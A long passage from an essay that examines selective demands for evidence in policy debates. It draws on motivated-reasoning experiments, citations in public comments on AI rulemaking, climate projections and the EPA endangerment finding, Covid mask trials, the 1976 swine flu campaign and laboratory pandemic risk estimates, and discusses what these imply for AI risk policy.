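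Both readers should still learn from the studies. A study that finds no deterrence should lower the first reader's confidence from 90% to 79%, and an equally good study that finds deterrence should bring it back to 90%. Guess and Coppock observed something similar: people rate unwelcome evidence lower but still shift their views towards it. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that even people whose views move apart may be evaluating the evidence without bias.

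Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, turn this into a general criticism of two common designs. In one, researchers describe identical methods as reaching a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they attribute identical information to a friendly or a hostile political source. Either change can affect more than what participants want to be true, because they may also find a different conclusion less plausible given what they already believe, or have reason to distrust a different source.

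The death-penalty ratings therefore show disagreement but cannot by themselves show a selective demand. The same is true of people's judgements of experts, because someone with good reason to think that the climate is warming also has some reason to doubt a scientist who says it is too early to tell. Even the saliva test is ambiguous, because most people who feel well have good grounds to expect a healthy result, and it is sensible to recheck a frightening one.

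But this defence is only as strong as the grounds for the original belief. Someone who became 90% sure by accepting weak studies and dismissing strong ones cannot use that confidence to justify dismissing the next strong study. Starting estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe rest largely on argument, since nobody has observed one, so any such estimate, low or high, is a fairly weak reason to reject a test result that points the other way. Honest differences in starting estimates may also partly explain why AI forecasters have failed to persuade one another.

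### Experiments that prior beliefs cannot easily explain

Tyler Hubeny and colleagues avoided the problem by creating the loyalties themselves. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, they gave more than 600 Americans a sham personality test and randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants judged whether statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece" were true.

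In one experiment, people randomly assigned to a team, such as Team Spain, more readily accepted statements that flattered their own team than statements that flattered the other one, on subjects such as Nobel Prizes. The researchers measured participants' ability to distinguish true statements from false ones separately from their general readiness to accept statements, and found that team membership shifted the readiness. This is a selective demand in the strict sense, because a randomly assigned team gives nobody a reason to judge the two kinds of statement differently. The experiment is less informative about how large the effect would be in a legislature, because little depended on the participants' answers, while a legislator assessing an AI bill has both stronger loyalties and more reason to get the facts right.

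Another experiment kept the evidence the same and changed the remedy. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed that people deny a problem partly because they dislike its usual solution. Participants read a scientific statement about rising temperatures, paired with either a government regulation or a free-market solution. Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014) reports that 55% of Republicans agreed with the statement when the solution was market-friendly, but only 22% when it was regulation. The solution made no difference to Democrats' belief. In a study of crime, however, people with liberal views on gun control played down violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

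A carbon tax is not evidence of how much the planet will warm, and random assignment should give both groups of Republicans similar prior beliefs, so the result is harder to justify than the death-penalty ratings. The experiment is less well controlled than the team experiment, because a text that recommends regulation may look partisan to Republicans, who may then trust its science less. Campbell and Kay say only that Republican scepticism "may be partly attributable" to dislike of the solutions.

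If the same thing happens with AI, some people doubt the danger because they dislike licensing, and others believe in it because they already wanted to restrain technology companies. One way to check is to change the proposed remedy. Someone who finds catastrophe implausible when the proposal is a licensing scheme, but plausible when it is a prize for safety research, is basing their estimate of the danger on the remedy. The drawbacks of licensing can justify requiring a higher probability of harm before acting, but not a lower estimate of that probability.

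Friesen, Campbell and Kay (2015), in *The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability*, come closest to studying selective demands for falsifiability. They showed 174 supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage supposed findings about how the children of same-sex couples fare. Participants tended to call the issue a matter of fact when the findings supported their side, and were more likely to call it a matter of moral opinion when the findings contradicted their side.

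The researchers found a similar result among 117 religious participants, according to Fradera (2015) in *When our beliefs are threatened by facts, we turn to unfalsifiable justifications*. Some participants read that the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, threatened religion, and others read that it did not. Those who read of a threat gave more weight to reasons such as "living a moral life would be impossible without God", and relatively less to historical and archaeological evidence. Friesen and Campbell add in Scientific American's *Why People "Fly from Facts"* that only the most religious participants turned to untestable reasons.

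A firm prior belief can justify doubting a particular finding about children, but it does not explain why such findings should stop being relevant. The marriage experiment is therefore better evidence of a selective demand than the death-penalty experiment. There is still an innocent explanation for some participants, who may have realised after losing the factual argument for their view that it had always rested on morals. Each participant also saw only one version, so the researchers observed a difference between groups but did not observe any individual switching.

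Their other two experiments tested whether untestable beliefs are easier to hold strongly. Among 103 religious participants, the most devout reported stronger beliefs after reading that science would never be able to test God's existence than after reading that it might one day. In the political experiment, the researchers reminded about half of 179 Americans that much of President Obama's performance could be measured. The reminder reduced the gap between his supporters' and opponents' ratings by about 40%. The samples were small, but the result gives some support to asking both sides of a dispute about AI rules to name measurable outcomes before arguing.

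### What commenters cite in AI rulemaking

Companies and advocacy groups write to regulators through lawyers and policy staff, so their standards may not shift the way individuals' do. Their submissions are a more direct record of those standards. When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it must invite public comments and consider them before issuing the final version. Agencies also invite comments when they are only gathering information.

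Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 proceedings about AI, called dockets, at ten agencies. They removed comments shorter than two pages, copies from mass campaigns and unusable files, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the citations. About four in five of the extracted citations were correct when checked against comments the researchers had labelled by hand.

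A typical business comment contained about four citations. The table shows other commenters' citation rates as multiples of the business rate, for comments of equal length. A dash means the difference from the business rate was not statistically clear.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Legal sources | Government sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| University | 2.4 | about 8 | – | – |
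| Civil society | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Government | 2.2 | 5.6 | – | 3.4 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | – | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Businesses cited mostly websites, and their expected number of research articles was 83% lower than that of websites. But their own comments understate what industry as a whole supplies, because trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited far more law. Companies may be leaving the formal argument to the associations.

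A common worry about AI regulation is "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over a regulator's decisions by supplying more technical material than anyone else can match. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that this happens through public comments alone, because businesses supplied less evidence than most other organizations. This does not rule out capture, since companies can also influence officials through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

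Showing regulatory capture would require evidence about the rules, and many of the dockets have not yet led to any rules. Even if a final rule matched a company's request, the agency might have had good independent reasons for it. Research on other rules is mixed. Alexander Love found that, across 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text, whereas Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules.

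Tran and colleagues also looked for commenters who cited their own organization's work. More than half did so at least once, but 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of all such citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society organizations, 10 businesses and 9 universities. Someone looking for self-serving evidence would do better to check each organization than to assume that such evidence comes from industry.

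The study contains a hint of a selective demand. Tran and colleagues argue that businesses' sparse citations conflict with their calls for "evidence-based policymaking", which they describe as a potential delay tactic. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies have used doubt about the science to delay regulation, but counting citations cannot show whether AI companies are doing the same. The companies that demand evidence may not be the ones that cite little. The researchers also did not examine what each citation was for, and a company can describe its own experience of running a system without citing anyone. A better test would identify companies that opposed a rule for lack of evidence and check how well they supported their own predictions of its cost.

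Political parties also draw on different evidence. In a study cited by Tran and colleagues, *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (2025), Furnas, LaPira and Wang examined the scientific papers cited by US congressional committees and party-aligned think tanks. Only 5% of those papers were cited by both sides.

The two sides share strikingly little common ground, but the figure alone does not show a double standard. They may write about different subjects, or choose different papers from a large literature without rejecting the rest. To establish a selective demand, researchers would have to show that one side dismisses a paper for methods it accepts in papers it likes. Even without a double standard, this lack of overlap makes arguments about evidence harder to settle, because each side can truthfully say that its opponents ignore most of the research it relies on.

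## How climate policy acts on model projections

People have argued over the evidence for climate rules for more than thirty years, long enough for some of the forecasts to be checked against what happened. Nobody could test those forecasts by experiment, because there is only one Earth, and a projection of the temperature in 2100 cannot be checked in time for any decision made today. When governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992, they relied instead on physical theory, measured trends and computer models.

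### What stood in for a direct test

In 1896 the chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that extra carbon dioxide, which absorbs heat radiating from the ground, would warm the planet. Measurements that began in 1958 later showed carbon dioxide building up, and thermometers recorded warming. A brighter sun would also warm the surface, so the warming trend alone does not identify the cause. But a model that Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald published in 1967 implied that carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, whereas a brighter sun should warm both. Satellites and weather balloons later recorded a cooling stratosphere, and ozone loss explains only part of that cooling.

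The models' forecasts of surface temperature took longer to check. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections, the oldest from 1970, with the warming that followed each one's publication, up to 2017 at the latest. It counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten projections were consistent, four had projected too much warming, and three had projected too little.

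A projection can miss because the model is wrong about the climate or because the modellers guessed wrong about how much greenhouse gas people would emit. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues also compared projected and observed warming per unit of forcing. Forcing is the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

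The correction could count against a model as well as in its favor, because the researchers used separate estimates of the forcing that actually occurred. It was therefore not just an excuse, though it may look like one because it attributes failed predictions to an auxiliary assumption. Five projections went from a fail to a pass after the correction, but a 1970 projection by Mitchell that had matched the observed temperatures went from a pass to a fail.

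The 17 results are not all independent, because three are scenarios run on the same model, which James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988. Several models from the 1970s were also accurate partly by luck. They ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which made the projected warming too fast, but they also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which lowered the projected temperatures.

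Later evaluations of climate projections have been mostly favourable. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, scored forecasts that the oil company's own scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003, and judged 63% to 83% of them accurate. But the accuracy of past models does not guarantee that a new one will be accurate. In 2022 Hausfather and other climate scientists warned that some of the newest models were projecting too much warming, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses the research, had already stopped treating all models as equally credible.

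None of these scores existed when governments first had to decide whether to act. Hausfather and colleagues left a 2007 projection out of their main count because ten years of observations were too few to evaluate it well. A government that insisted in 1988 on seeing Hansen's projections scored before acting would probably have waited well over a decade, while emissions continued.

### Demands for certainty

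Some companies tried to delay regulation by casting doubt on the science. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway trace this strategy to the tobacco industry, where an executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". They follow a small group of prominent physicists who later questioned the evidence on acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. One of them, Frederick Seitz, had overseen a research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. As long as the burden of proof lay with those who wanted rules, opponents could delay them by keeping the question open, without having to show that cigarettes or carbon dioxide were harmless.

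The Global Climate Coalition, which represented oil, coal and car companies, provides the clearest sign of a selective demand. Andrew Revkin of the *New York Times* reported in *Industry Ignored Its Scientists on Climate* (2009) that in 1995 the coalition's own advisers wrote that the potential effect of human emissions on climate could not be denied. They also called the rival explanations unconvincing in their draft, but the coalition left that part out of the version it circulated. In public, it kept emphasising doubts about the mainstream view.

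The sociologists William Freudenburg, Robert Gramling and Debra Davidson named the tactic in *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods* (2008). They begin with Popper's point that science can refute a claim but never finally prove one. Most findings about environmental harm are also probabilistic. Opponents who persuade a regulator to wait for scientific certainty can therefore delay almost any rule, often for decades, without winning the scientific argument.

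Honest sceptics and companies trying to delay regulation may ask for the same evidence, and some of the uncertainty was real. From 1979 until 2013, the usual estimate of the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide was about 1.5 to 4.5 °C. But that range gave no reason to expect the low end, and people who cited it as grounds for waiting rarely mentioned that warming could also exceed the central estimate.

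Scientists' own habits may add to the campaigns' effect. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, argue that climate scientists tend to understate future climate change, partly because their profession values restraint and they fear being called alarmist. For example, the IPCC's 2007 sea-level projections left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because nobody could model it well. The omission was cautious in one sense, but it set a possible danger to zero in the figures most people read.

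Slightly more of the scored surface temperature projections ran too warm than too cool, so they do not support a general tendency to understate. Brysse and colleagues also acknowledge some overprediction. Their case is stronger for sea level than for climate science as a whole.

### When a worst case became "business as usual"

Climate researchers have also overstated likely emissions. Climate models take a path of future emissions as input, and in the 2010s researchers shared four standard paths, each named after the radiative forcing it would reach in 2100. RCP 8.5 was the highest. Its designers meant it as a high-emissions path in a world without climate policy, but many scientists and journalists called it "business as usual", as though the world were heading there.

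The label can inflate an estimate of harm. Suppose warming would cause $10 trillion of damage on the highest path, which has a 10% chance, and $2 trillion on a middle one, which has a 90% chance. The expected damage is 0.1 × $10 trillion + 0.9 × $2 trillion, or $2.8 trillion. Someone who presents $10 trillion as the likely cost of doing nothing has overstated it more than threefold, even if every calculation in the model is right.

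Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi objected in 2017 that such scenarios assumed an implausible return to coal. In 2020 Hausfather, the lead author of the study that scored past projections, argued in *Nature* with Glen Peters that the "business as usual" story was misleading. Other climate scientists were irritated. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, complained that a newspaper column dismissing rapid emission cuts had relied heavily on an earlier piece by Hausfather. The column's use of that piece may be a good reason to choose words carefully, but it doesn't affect how likely the scenario is. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase but thought the point "just not very substantive".

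*RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) gave the most direct defence of the scenario, reporting that it was within 1% of total historical emissions and was the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. The historical match is weak evidence because the standard emissions paths had barely separated by then. The mid-century claim is more relevant, but it depends on a forecast of how governments and energy markets will behave, which is what the critics disputed.

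Practice has moved towards the critics' position. In its 2021 report, the IPCC still used a scenario similar to RCP 8.5 but said that recent changes in energy made emissions that high unlikely. *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, a 2025 White House executive order, cited RCP 8.5 as an example of misleading science. The scenario still has legitimate uses, such as testing whether a flood barrier would survive the worst case, provided that nobody presents that case as the forecast. But anyone who treated RCP 8.5 as the likely future while dismissing industry's cost estimates for assuming the worst was making a selective demand.

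### The endangerment finding

The US Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The act tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate vehicle emissions that contribute to pollution that may "reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare, wording that allows the agency to act on a projection. In December 2009 EPA found that six greenhouse gases met this standard, and this "endangerment finding" became the basis for its limits on vehicle emissions of those gases. A federal appeals court upheld the finding in 2012 and rejected the argument that the science was too uncertain.

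In July 2025 the EPA proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The agency drew on a report the Energy Department had commissioned from five researchers known for criticising mainstream climate assessments. They argued that many models exaggerate warming and that the economic damage is smaller than commonly believed. More than 85 scientists published a long rebuttal, and the US National Academies concluded that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009.

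EPA rescinded the finding in February 2026, mainly for legal reasons. It now reads "air pollution" in this part of the Act to mean pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, and it holds that Congress never clearly authorised it to set national climate policy. In *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the agency says it does not rely on the Energy Department report and does not need to resolve the scientific questions.

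EPA's other reason is that the rules are futile, and it supports this claim with climate models. Assuming for the sake of argument that the models are valid, it calculates that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from US vehicles would reduce warming by only 0.037 °C by 2100. Arguing from an opponent's premises in this way is fair. In terms of the action threshold, EPA is claiming that *r*, the fraction of the risk removed, is tiny.

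But EPA dismisses the effect partly because it is smaller than the 0.14 °C by which measured global temperature varied between 2016 and 2025. An effect can matter even if it is too small to detect, like the extra mutations that Weinberg would have needed 8 billion mice to confirm. It is more useful to compare the value of the avoided warming with the cost of the rules. EPA's approach would also excuse almost any contributor to a shared problem, because a country could divide its emissions into sources small enough for each to look negligible. In 2009 the agency addressed this problem by saying that contributors "must do their part", even though it put US vehicles at only 4.3% of global emissions.

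The two sides, then, have invoked quite different standards, and each has consequences for other risks:

| Standard | Who invoked it | What it would mean if applied generally |
|---|---|---|
| Harm can reasonably be anticipated | EPA in 2009 | Agencies could act on well-supported projections before the harm occurs |
| The science must be certain | Industry campaigns, and some who commented in favour of the repeal | Very few preventive rules would survive |
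| The rule must make a material difference by itself | EPA in 2026 | Agencies could rarely regulate one small source of a shared problem |

EPA was less cautious about its own forecasts. Its public summary, *Final Rule* (2026), says the repeal "will save Americans over $1.3 trillion", a forecast that nobody could test before the decision either.

The courts have not yet ruled on the repeal, which states, cities and environmental groups challenged in the federal appeals court in Washington. Menton (2026), a blogger who opposes the finding, reports in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* that most of the challengers asked in July for a 30-day pause because EPA had replaced its futility analysis after the public had commented on the earlier one. By mid-August neither side had begun filing its main arguments.

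Jones (2026), in *EPA Power Repeal Draws New Court Challenges*, reports that on 14 September EPA also repealed the 2024 carbon limits for power plants and proposed to remove their remaining greenhouse gas standards, and that opponents have sued over the repeal too. These actions are awkward for the government, whose Justice Department has told the Supreme Court that states cannot make oil companies pay for climate damage because regulating these emissions is EPA's job (Chemnick 2026, *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*).

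### What carries over to AI

AI forecasters can learn most from how Hausfather and colleagues assessed the physics in climate models separately from the emissions assumptions. They could do this only because they selected papers that gave future carbon dioxide levels as well as temperatures. A forecast of AI harm also combines a guess about what people will do, such as how much computing power developers will buy, with a claim about how the resulting systems will behave. If forecasters publish both, others can score them separately, and a wrong guess about investment will neither discredit nor excuse the claim about behavior.

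Debates over AI could also easily repeat the confusion over RCP 8.5. A detailed story about an AI catastrophe or an industry ruined by regulation can help people prepare, but readers will take it for a prediction unless the writer says how likely it is.

It is harder to say whether models and simulations of AI risk deserve the trust that climate models have earned. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence for policy alongside observed harms. This seems right in principle, since the first climate agreements would have been impossible without modelling. But climate models rest on physics that scientists had tested independently, and they forecast temperatures, which thermometers record every day. Researchers can measure how quickly AI systems improve at various tasks, but they have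 no established theory that links test scores to the probability of mass death the way physics links carbon dioxide to warming.

The contrast with AI is smaller for the worst climate outcomes. Climate models' good record on average temperature does little to show how fast the West Antarctic ice sheet could collapse, and estimates of that speed also rest on extrapolation. Someone who supports precautions against such a collapse, but dismisses AI catastrophe because its forecasters have no track record, needs a better reason for treating the two differently. One such reason is that geological evidence shows seas stood several metres higher in earlier warm periods, so large ice sheets have shrunk before. There is no comparable record of what happens after a species builds machines more capable than itself.

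## How pandemic policy acts before trials are finished

A new virus can cross the world in weeks, whereas governments have argued about climate change for decades. Health officials can test many of their measures in randomised trials, an advantage over climate scientists, but the trials usually finish after the decision has been made. During Covid, people wanted far more evidence for some measures than for others.

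### Masks in 2020

At the start of the pandemic, the World Health Organization, the US Surgeon General and Canada's chief public health officer all discouraged people without symptoms from wearing masks. On 3 April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended cloth masks wherever people could not easily keep their distance. No trial of masks against Covid had finished by then. *Does Collective Interest or Self-Interest Motivate Mask Usage as a Preventive Measure* (van der Linden and Savoie, 2020) calls the change in advice one of the most significant policy reversals of the pandemic.

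Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, and her colleagues had argued for masks using the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require action against serious harm before the harm is proved. Critics replied that the group had misapplied the principle, gone beyond the research and ignored possible harms. In *Face coverings for the public*, Greenhalgh (2020) answered that the evidence also included basic science, mathematical models, case studies and natural experiments, and that the critics were wrong to rank one kind of systematic review above all of these.

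Masks are cheap, so recommending them requires less evidence, and evidence of this kind may well be enough. But accepting a wider range of evidence also gives advocates more room to choose the results that support their position. In early 2020, the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine also had promising laboratory results, but it did not help Covid patients.

In the first trial of masks against Covid, in Denmark, researchers recruited 6,024 people and advised half of them to wear surgical masks outside the home. According to *COVID-19 false dichotomies and a comprehensive review of the evidence*, the odds of infection were 18% lower in the mask group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 46% lower to 23% higher, so the trial could not rule out a useful benefit or a modest harm. It also measured only whether masks protected the wearer, while the CDC had hoped they would also protect other people.

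*Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages. In half of them, the researchers handed out masks, explained why masks mattered, recruited local leaders to set an example and sent people to remind anyone without a mask. Abaluck says in *A conversation with Jason Abaluck, Professor, Economics, Yale University School of Management* that mask wearing rose by about 30 percentage points and Covid fell by about 10%, and that a larger rise in mask wearing might reduce infections further.

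That result is also in doubt. *Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial* found that the villager groups with and without the programme differed in size by about as much as they differed in infections. The trial's staff knew which villages were getting masks, and the reanalysis concludes that this biased whom they counted. Under simpler statistical tests, the fall in infections was no longer significant. The best trial available had therefore not settled the question 21 months after the CDC's recommendation.

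### "No evidence that it works"

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, updated its review of masks and other physical measures in January 2023. The review concluded that wearing masks in the community probably made little or no difference to confirmed flu or Covid infections, and its lead author, Tom Jefferson, told an interviewer that there was no evidence they made any difference. Scientific American collected some of the resulting headlines, including "Masks Still Don't Work".

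Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, objected in the *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread'* (2023) that the results were inconclusive. The pooled estimate was close to no effect, but its confidence interval ran from a 28% reduction in infections to a 42% increase.

There may be no evidence that masks work because nobody has looked, or because the studies were too small. Evidence that masks do not work has to come from a study that would probably have found a worthwhile effect if there were one. Suppose 2% of people would catch a virus during a trial without masks, and 1.8% with them. Researchers would need about 73,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. With 3,000 in each group, roughly the size of the Danish trial, they would miss the effect about nine times in ten.

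An inconclusive trial can still be informative. The Danish researchers designed their trial to detect a halving of infections, and the result makes so large an effect unlikely, at least from advising people to wear masks. Anyone who had predicted a halving should have become less confident, while someone who expected a 10% reduction had little reason to change their mind.

The two sides also disagreed about what the trials had tested. In the trial with the most weight in Cochrane's analysis, 42.3% of people wore masks where researchers promoted them and 13.3% did elsewhere, so the review measured the effect of promoting masks rather than of wearing them. Jefferson's side reasonably answers that promotion is what a government can do. But a person deciding whether to wear a mask on a crowded bus needs to know the effect of wearing one.

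Soares-Weiser had hoped to make the review's summary clearer on this point. In June 2024 Cochrane dropped the plan, saying that the changes would not affect the review's scientific integrity. Jefferson's newsletter, Trust the Evidence, welcomed the decision in *Cochrane U-turn on masks* and accused the editor of undermining the review under pressure. Greenhalgh's complaint was about a 2020 version of the review, which excluded all the evidence on masks except 14 randomised trials. In *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health*, she pointed out that only one of these trials concerned mask wearing by the public, and it was not about Covid.

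### Drugs, distancing and school closures

Matthews (2021), a physician in Detroit, accused health authorities of a double standard in *Mask mandates in light of DANMASK-19*. Leading scientists had insisted on randomised trials before using hydroxychloroquine, and the trials found harm and no benefit. Matthews asked why the same scientists had not been as careful about masks.

Part of the difference is justified. A drug can injure the person who takes it, and doctors could test this one within months because hospitals had many patients whose outcomes they would soon know. These are good reasons to wait for trials of the drug while advising people to wear masks, but weaker reasons to fine people who refuse to wear them. American regulators were also less strict about the drug than Matthews suggests. They authorised it for some hospital patients in March 2020, on weak evidence, and withdrew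 the authorisation in June.

School closures are harder to defend on these grounds. Governments closed schools and ordered people to keep their distance without a completed trial of either measure against Covid. They relied on models and on experience with influenza, which spreads readily among children. Closing a school deprives children of months of teaching, a much greater burden than wearing a mask, so it should have needed stronger evidence of a benefit. In March 2020, when hospitals were filling up and nobody knew how deadly the virus was, the possible harm from it may have been large enough to justify a short closure anyway. That argument became weaker with every month that officials could have collected evidence and did not.

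Science Feedback's *Multiple studies show face masks reduce spread of COVID-19* notes that Cochrane's review also covered distancing, quarantine and screening at borders, but the headlines were about masks. A person who rejected masks for lack of trials while accepting school closures was making a selective demand, unless they could point to a relevant difference between the two. School closures are more disruptive than masks, but that difference is a reason to ask for stronger evidence for closures.

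Trials are possible during emergencies. For three weeks, researchers in Oslo randomly chose each day which grocery stores would have free masks at the entrance. *The Effectiveness of Free Face Mask Distribution on Use of Face Masks* reports that this raised mask wearing by 6 percentage points. The trial did not measure infections. Officials could also have chosen at random which schools reopened first.

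### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In early 1976 several soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one died after leaving his sickbed for a forced march. Harvey Fineberg, who later investigated the episode for the government, told WNYC Studios that the cause was swine flu, the type of virus then blamed for the pandemic of 1918–19. Nobody knew whether it would spread beyond the base. In March David Sencer, the director of the CDC, gave his superiors two weeks to decide whether to vaccinate the whole country, and President Ford agreed.

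More than 40 million Americans received the swine flu vaccine, according to Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), but the disease never reappeared. Officials suspended the campaign in December after linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often paralyses people and sometimes kills them. Later studies estimated about one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 people. Public health authorities lost much of their credibility.

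The false alarm does not show that the government was wrong to respond. The 1918 pandemic killed about 675,000 Americans, so even a 2% chance of a repeat would have meant 13,500 expected deaths. The mistake was to treat the decision as a choice between vaccinating everyone and doing nothing. In a chapter called *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer had joined two decisions with different deadlines. Manufacturers had to start buying eggs to grow the vaccine almost at once, but nobody had to be injected yet. The government could have had the vaccine made and begun mass vaccination only after a second outbreak of a size set in advance. Sceptical state officials claimed afterwards that they could have planned and completed vaccination within two months of such an outbreak.

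Congress's auditors recommended setting points at which officials would formally review such a programme. Neustadt and Fineberg thought that reviews would achieve little unless officials had first written down their assumptions, such as that one dose per person would be enough and that manufacturers would not need a new liability law. Children's doses proved a problem, and Congress had to pass the law. One adviser had asked Sencer what evidence would make the government change course, and what it would do instead, but the advisory committee never answered.

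Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant health secretary, were proud of refusing to put a number on the chance of a pandemic, which they called a strong possibility of unknown probability. As with Coxon's "could", almost nothing would count against such a claim. By July no further outbreak had appeared, but a pandemic was still possible, so Ford had no stated reason to reconsider. If Sencer and Cooper had forecast a 10% chance in March, someone would have had a reason to ask in July how the figure had changed.

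One expert told Neustadt and Fineberg that the committee's reasoning amounted to a table with four boxes: pandemic or no pandemic, with or without a vaccination programme. Only a pandemic without a programme counted as avoidable harm. This treats a false alarm as harmless, so any chance of a pandemic, however small, would justify vaccinating everyone.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

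Virologists sometimes alter a virus to learn what would make it spread more easily or infect new species. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam adapted H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. Such work might help people prepare for a natural pandemic, but it might also start a pandemic. In 2014 the White House paused funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. Nobody has established that an altered virus has ever caused a pandemic, although the origins of Covid and of a 1977 flu epidemic remain in dispute.

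The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby used records of laboratory infections to estimate that each laboratory doing such work had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis that compares the rival figures, reports their estimate that such a pandemic would kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people.

Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), started from the same US records and reached a very different answer for his own laboratory:

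| Step | Fouchier's assumption | Resulting probability per worker per year |
|---|---|---|
| A worker catches a virus | Fewer than 1 in 70,000, since the records show no viral infections | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | Reduce the risk tenfold | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Vaccination | Prevents 65% of infections | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | Prevent 80% of the rest | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
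| The infected worker passes the virus on | At most 3 in 100,000, mainly because of quarantine and reduced shedding of virus | 3 × 10⁻¹² |

With ten workers, that is less than one escape every 33 billion years. Even the lowest figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby is over three million times higher.

Fouchier multiplies the effects of the safeguards as though they fail independently, but some of them depend on a worker noticing the exposure. A worker who does not notice will neither take the drugs nor go into quarantine. By Fouchier's figures, the drugs reduce the risk of an escape fivefold and quarantine reduces it a hundredfold, so losing both makes an escape 500 times as likely. If workers missed just one exposure in ten, the overall risk would be about 50 times his estimate. He considers missed exposures unlikely because staff monitor the equipment closely. He also admits that the tenfold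 reduction in the second row is an assumption.

The starting figure is also disputed. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, point out that finding no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is consistent with a true rate of up to 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15% a year. Workers abroad had caught viruses in high-security laboratories, and many infections go unreported. The 70,000 person-years also include people who spent little time in the laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby preferred a US government institute's records, which counted hours actually worked and gave about a 1% chance of infection per 2,000 hours, roughly a full-time year. That is more than 600 times Fouchier's starting figure.

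Klotz (2015) rejected Fouchier's figure for onward spread but accepted his infection rate, which gives a 0.0003 chance of an infection reaching the community from 30 laboratories over ten years. If one such infection in ten caused a pandemic that killed 140 million people, the expected toll would be 4,200 deaths. Whether that justifies a ban depends on how many deaths the research would prevent. Fouchier argues that nature is far more likely than a laboratory to produce the next pandemic. That is a reason to prepare for natural pandemics, but it justifies these experiments only if they help more than safer research would. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) put the burden of proving this on the researchers.

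During the pause, the government commissioned an assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the firm put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from all such US research at 0.002% to 0.1%. This range is much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures than to Fouchier's. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (2017), Ritterson and Casagrande, who worked on the assessment, called for more research on laboratory accidents. Measuring how often workers overlook an exposure, for instance, would replace one of the most important guesses with data.

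The government has since become stricter without resolving this disagreement. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that seek, achieve or have a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment, if serious harm to society could follow. An independent board must review less clear cases, where experts see a "non-trivial likelihood" of such an outcome. These probabilities concern what the experiment will produce, and the policy sets no minimum probability that the product will escape.

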